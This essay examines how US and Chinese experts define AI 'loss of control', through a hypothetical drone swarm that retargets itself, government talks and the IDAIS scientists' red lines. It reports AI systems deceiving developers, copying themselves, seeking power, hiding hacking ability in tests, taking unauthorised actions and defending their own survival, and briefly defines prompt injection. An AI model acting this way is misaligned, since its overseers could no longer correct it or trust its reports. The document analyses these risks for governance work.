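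*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as threats.

Having one word makes some sense because the two problems overlap. Li lists "safety guardrails" among the measures against loss of control. These guardrails are also supposed to stop data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. An attacker who succeeds may put the system beyond its owner's control. Where the difference matters, negotiators could say "accidents" or "attacks", since Chinese has separate words for those.

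### A swarm that changes its targets

Suppose a commander sends 40 drones to destroy five radar vehicles on an island. She checks and approves all five targets before the launch. On the way, the drones find that two of the vehicles are gone. They compare camera images, pick out a lorry with a dish on its roof and, without asking anyone, redirect some of the drones to attack it. The commander can follow all this on a screen and recall the drones as long as the radio link works.

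Both glossaries have an entry on swarms. The American entry describes vehicles that coordinate their own actions "under some degree of mission-level human direction". The Chinese entry begins with a national standard's definition of an AI cluster as computing units under unified control, which fits a data centre better than a swarm. It then defines swarm intelligence as the ability of many simple individuals to complete a shared task by cooperating, which they can do without central control.

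| | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weapon | autonomous, because it selects and attacks a target by itself | intelligent; not "unacceptable", because a human chose the first targets and can recall it |
| Meaningful human control over the attack on the lorry | doubtful, because the commander knew nothing about the lorry when she approved the mission | no, because nobody confirmed the new target |
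| Loss of control while the radio works | no, because she can still direct the drones | yes, if she intended to hit only the five vehicles |
| Loss of control after the enemy jams the radio | yes | yes |

Once jammed, the swarm also no longer counts as "acceptable", because nobody can halt it. It still isn't "unacceptable", since it does not kill indiscriminately or learn new functions.

The glossaries agree on whether control has been lost when the radio fails, but they may disagree when the radio is working. That disagreement could be dangerous in a crisis. Suppose the drones are American, the lorry is Chinese, and an American officer phones Beijing to say, "We never lost control of them." He means that his side could have recalled the drones at any time. But by the Chinese definition, a system under control is doing what people intended, so he seems to be admitting that the attack on the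 lorry was deliberate.

Conversely, a Chinese officer might report *shikong* because some drones had chosen the wrong lorry, and the Americans might conclude that nobody could stop the swarm. Both officers would do better to avoid the word "control" and say whether the drones did what their side wanted and whether their side can stop them now.

### From the glossaries to government talks

In June 2026 CISS published a report that also avoids relying on the word. Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, look back on 14 rounds of talks with Brookings and three reports on terminology from each side. One contributor, Qi Haotian 祁昊天 of Peking University, wants a channel between the two countries with a narrow purpose. In an emergency, officials would use it to find out whether a dangerous anomaly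 in an AI system was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". They would exchange a few facts:

- when it happened and what it affected
- how confident they were about who had caused it
- any signs that someone had faked it
- what they had done to contain it

They would leave the question of blame until later. The two officers in the swarm example could have used such a form.

Qi also questions human control as a safeguard. He thinks AI could "seduce" commanders into escalating a conflict, and he points out that AI enters strategic decisions at many points in a long chain of people and machines. A human who confirms a target, as the Chinese glossary requires, may be relying on a recommendation from one machine and a picture of the battlefield from another.

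Other contributors to the report share some of the philosophers' concerns. Sun lists loss of control over advanced systems among the risks that both countries face, and asks how people can preserve "human agency and a sense of value". Lu Chuanying 鲁传颖 observes that the concept of artificial general intelligence does not appear explicitly in China's strategy documents. In the 2025 webinar he doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao Qian said that Chinese experts were debating the question fiercely. People who expect no such system soon will probably take "loss of control" to refer to drones, while those who expect one may think of superintelligence.

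The dialogue's influence on governments is hard to measure. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, credited the publication of the glossary. The talks may have helped, but there is little reason to credit the glossary, because the Brookings and Tsinghua experts had already reached the same view on nuclear weapons by the spring of 2024, months before either glossary appeared.

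The two governments held their own first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not formally discuss its risks for two years. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. China announced the dialogue without giving details of what it would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which CISS and Brookings experts had discussed in Munich that February. Americans would classify this as misuse, though part of it would count as loss of control under Li's entry.

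Progress took longer than the four to eight weeks Bessent had estimated. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that officials had held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

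The United States and China use different names for their talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI, but Xinhua's report uses only the term "artificial intelligence". If the new name covers all AI, it includes systems as simple as spam filters, and Zhao and Yang Qingfeng will need another word for the machines they write about.

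In October, experts at a Brookings event were still suggesting practical ways to run the dialogue. In the latest report, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026), the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched it. Xinhua's announcement of the incident channel does not define an AI-related incident, so the officials who staff the channel will have to do so before the first call.

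## What Chinese scientists have signed on loss of control

Scientists from China and the West have been more specific than their governments about what an AI system must not do. Since October 2023, a group of them has met five times in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued a joint statement each time. Andrew Yao 姚期智, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, started the series with Zhang Ya-Qin 张亚勤, a former president of the search company Baidu, and two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research group FAR.AI's website, the organiser takes no money from corporate AI labs.

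### Five joint statements

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives their statement in English and Chinese. They warned of a serious risk that future AI systems would escape human control, and wrote that even aligned systems "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". Kulveit and colleagues developed a full theory of this second danger more than a year later. The Beijing and Venice statements did not discuss it.

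| Meeting | Claim about control | Main measures | Signatories working in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | future systems may escape human control altogether | registration of powerful models; red lines, not yet specified; shutdown of any system that crosses one, with all its copies | 4: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI |
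| Beijing, March 2024 | risks of misuse and loss of control could grow greatly as AI nears human intelligence | five red lines, registration, international audits | 13, including the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and ByteDance's head of research |
| Venice, September 2024 | loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all humanity | emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, research on verification | 12, including Zhipu AI's chief scientist |
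| Shanghai, July 2025 | some systems can already undermine their creators' control, and tend to | safety evaluations, monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify | 15, including two managers from CAICT, the state research institute |
| London, April 2026 | loss of control is one of the risks ahead | tests before release, delayed release, access controls, screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

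At Ditchley the scientists wrote about losing control of future systems. By Shanghai they had examples of models deceiving their developers, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* quotes them saying that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine control.

The statement they wrote in London is mostly about people using AI to carry out attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the full text, which warns that within a year groups with very few resources will gain some state-level means of cyberattack. They mention loss of control only in the last paragraph, as a later danger, and say the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it.

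Twenty-five people who work in mainland China signed at least one of the first four statements. (This counts Zhang Ya-Qin as a Venice signatory, as FAR.AI's page does, although the organisers' list under that statement omits him.) Fourteen are researchers in computer science and AI. Five run, finance or do research for companies. The other six work on policy, diplomacy or standards, including Fu Ying 傅莹, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan 薛澜, a policy scholar who advises the State Council. None of the 25 is a professional philosopher, though Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also signed in Beijing.

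### The English and Chinese versions

Where the Ditchley versions differ, the Chinese is stronger, though a reader might expect it to be milder because officials in Beijing would read it.

| Statement | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI "may pose an existential risk" | 将对全人类构成生存性风险 | the Chinese says that it *will* |
| Ditchley | developers should demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须……以获得监管机构的批准 | the Chinese says that they *must*, in order to obtain approval |
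| Venice | "loss of human control or malicious use" | 滥用或失控 | the Chinese puts misuse first and doesn't mention malice |
| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | 数千亿美元……数千万条生命 | the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

The second difference, which could matter to a company, is that only the Chinese version mentions regulators' approval. In both versions, developers should prove a model safe before releasing it, but the mention of approval makes the Chinese requirement sound closer to a licence.

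The Chinese scientists signed the same statement as their colleagues, and the London figures look like a translation error, since one is ten times too low and the other ten times too high. Neither is good evidence that the Chinese scientists were more alarmed.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) gives the official Chinese translation of the Venice statement, in which "loss of human control" becomes *shikong*. In the Tsinghua glossary, that word also covers a system that fails to do what people intended, so a Chinese reader may take the warning more broadly than an English reader would.

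### Red lines that describe behaviour

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was the first in the series to specify the red lines. It lists five things that no AI system should do or, in some cases, be able to do.

1. Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
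2. Act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

An inspector can apply this list without deciding whether AI is a subject. For copying, the inspector only has to check whether there is a second copy on another server. The signatories defined deception by its effect on people, so the inspector doesn't have to show that a model believes one thing and says another. Even a Marxist who denies that machines believe anything could apply that definition. If a model does badly on every hacking test but hacks well in practice, its regulators have misunderstood what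 it can do, and it has crossed the line regardless of what, if anything, was going on inside it.

"Unduly" is the vaguest word on the list. An agent that buys office supplies might ask for a larger budget because prices have risen. Somebody has to decide how much power is too much for it, and the answer depends on the office rather than on the agent's mind.

For copying, cyberattacks and deception, the signatories ruled out the ability as well as the act. The landlord's agent from the discussion of Marxism would have crossed the first line as soon as it had the passwords and knew how to use them, even before it copied itself. This standard is useful because engineers can test for an ability on a sealed network before anything goes wrong, but it is also very strict. In London the scientists wrote that some AI systems can now carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks, which suggests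 that models are close to crossing the fourth line or have already crossed it. The Ditchley signatories had wanted any system that crossed a red line to be terminated immediately, but in London the scientists asked for tests, identity checks and delays.

To give regulators some notice, the Venice signatories had proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might soon cross a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, the developer would have to make a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists, as engineers do in other fields where mistakes can kill people.

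Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, described the Beijing statement as a call to put a 紧箍咒 on AI. This is the spell in *Journey to the West* that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. Zhao Tingyang hopes that a superintelligence would resemble the Monkey King after he becomes a Buddha and no longer wants anything, whereas the signatories ask only for AI to be restrained.

Some signatories talk about AI quite differently outside the statements. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Liu Fangxi, who thinks this picture of AI is mistaken, could still accept all five red lines. Zeng Yi signed the red lines, though he calls risk prevention "passive" in his slides and would like to move on to symbiosis.

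### How many other experts agree

Twenty-five signatures from people at invited meetings are weak evidence of what the thousands of other AI researchers in China think. Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked more widely in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", then for terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to scholars at institutions that advise the government.

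They found that an influential minority of Chinese scholars had expressed concern about existential risk. In a 2020 paper, Fang Bingxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, wrote that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could harm people in doing so. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe.

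Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged such risks, and they say their search was not systematic. Their method can show that concern exists but not how common it is. It could easily fill a page with quotations whether 5% or 50% of the Chinese experts who have written about advanced AI feared a catastrophe. Of the seven quotations from China that they print on safety and security, three come from a single document by the standards committee TC260, and two of those three are about politically forbidden content.

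In the third passage, TC260 tells companies to be cautious with any AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The Beijing signatories wanted to ban the same kinds of behaviour, and TC260 includes them in a technical document for companies without any philosophical discussion.

Other collections have similar limits. MIRI compiled only what it called "promising signals" from China. A count of papers is less selective. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months, including some on testing language models for power-seeking. But 11 groups wrote a substantial portion of these papers, so this too was the work of a fairly small community.

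Broader scientific bodies seem to prioritize risks other than loss of control. In April 2026, Chinese science and technology associations issued an initiative calling for AI to remain under human control, but the risks China Daily mentions in its report are algorithm abuse, false information, leaks of private data and model manipulation.

### How China got an AI safety association

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, traced how the concerned minority built an institution. They conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Because they studied a successful effort, their findings are much better evidence of how the people involved got their way than of what those people's colleagues thought.

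In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI. Some Chinese experts wanted one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. A month later the Party's leaders called for a system of AI safety supervision. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not mention losing control of AI. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, apparently competing to become the national institute. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent it already.

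In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, CAICT and others launched a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which reverses the English order by putting development before safety.

Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represented China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not test models itself, though some of its members did. They thought the government backed it mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The association's role has since grown slightly. At its Shanghai meeting in July 2025, CAICT and other members presented *中国人工智能安全承诺框架*, voluntary commitments for Chinese companies that added the risks of frontier AI to an earlier version. Tsinghua I-AIIG, the policy institute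 that Xue leads, said in July 2026 that the association would continue researching safety evaluation and promote safety standards.

Singer and colleagues profile four people as its builders: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, all IDAIS signatories. Xue had also chaired the committee that wrote "always under human control" into the Ethical Norms of 2021, so official texts and scientists' statements that agree about control are sometimes the work of the same person.

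### The strategic critique

Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese glossary team, is suspicious of the whole discussion of existential risk. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, asks why experts keep agreeing that there is a threat to human survival and then go back to competing. She answers that defining the risk has become part of the competition, and that American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley's companies look indispensable. She thinks people first construct a story about risk and then deduce the technical threats from it.

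She is right that the companies benefit. But rivals can fail to cooperate against a danger they both believe in, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the companies' failure to unite is weak evidence that anyone constructed the danger.

The obvious reply to Dong is that Chinese scientists raised the alarm themselves. Fang's paper came out two years before ChatGPT, and Singer and colleagues trace concern among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. Yao warned of a new species at a conference in Shanghai. In April 2026, Xue and Zeng went to Capitol Hill at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation and argued, with two scholars from Western universities, that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and not science fiction (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Fu Ying, who heads Dong's own centre at Tsinghua, signed the statements in Beijing,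 Venice and Shanghai.

This reply shows that the fear is not only American. American companies may still benefit from it, since even a sincere Chinese warning about frontier models also advertises them.

The way Dong sorts narratives by country is less convincing. She presents "AI safety is a global public good" as a Chinese narrative that challenges Western dominance, but Bengio and Russell signed a statement with those words at Ditchley in 2023. The Chinese version of that statement called safety a 共同利益 ("common interest"). The economists' term for a public good, 公共产品, did not appear in the Chinese text until the Venice statement.

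She also doesn't deny that the technical problem is real. In the same essay she says that recognising a risk as constructed "doesn't mean denying reality", and that safeguards remain essential. A year later, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) cited British tests in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions. She saw these as a sign of how hard it is to keep capable systems under control, which is close to what the Shanghai signatories had said.

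### Why they signed

Philosophy is one possible reason why some Chinese scientists take loss of control seriously, but it has at least four rivals.

Technical evidence explains very well why the wording changed between Ditchley and Shanghai. It can't explain how the concern began, because Fang and others were worried before any model had deceived its developers in a test. It also doesn't explain why some people who have seen the same evidence remain calm.

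**International contact** is a possible explanation that fits the timing. Chinese experts began to press for a safety institute after Britain and the United States had founded theirs, and the contact continues. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions that the organisers visited Yao's college in March 2026, a month before the London meeting. But the scientists' concern may also have led to the contact, since organisers of AI safety conferences tend to invite people who already worry about the subject.

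**Institutional interest** could explain some of the signatures. At Ditchley and in Beijing, the scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, which would benefit safety researchers. The association's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. This explanation works less well for the chief executive of Zhipu AI, who signed a statement whose proposals would require companies like his to register their models and prove them safe. He may have expected such rules to burden smaller rivals more, but there is no evidence of that.

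Diplomacy explains the state's support better than it explains the scientists' opinions. A government that wants a seat at international meetings needs experts who can discuss the topics raised there. Diplomacy may also help to explain why the bad actors named in the London statement are terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, whom Washington and Beijing can both oppose without accusing each other. Before the two governments began talks, Xiao Qian wrote that their countries had started to converge on the importance of AI safety, citing recent remarks by the heads of leading laboratories in both.

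By comparison, there is little evidence that philosophy shaped the statements. They cite the Cold War, Chernobyl and engineering practice, but not Marx or Confucius. One institutional link is the Berggruen Institute, which published Song's collection of Chinese philosophy and co-hosted the Venice meeting, and whose president signed the statement. Zeng is the clearest example of a Chinese signatory with a developed philosophical view of AI, and in 2023 he held that machines have no "I" at all.

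Zeng's example suggests that philosophy may matter mainly by not stopping people from signing. Someone who thinks AI is a tool can still sign a ban on tools that copy themselves. Philosophy would matter more if it had kept others from signing. According to Tsinghua AIR, only some of the participants at Ditchley signed the statement. To find out whether it did, a researcher could ask the rest whether they doubted the evidence, disliked the measures, lacked their employers' permission, or did not believe that a machine could escape human control.
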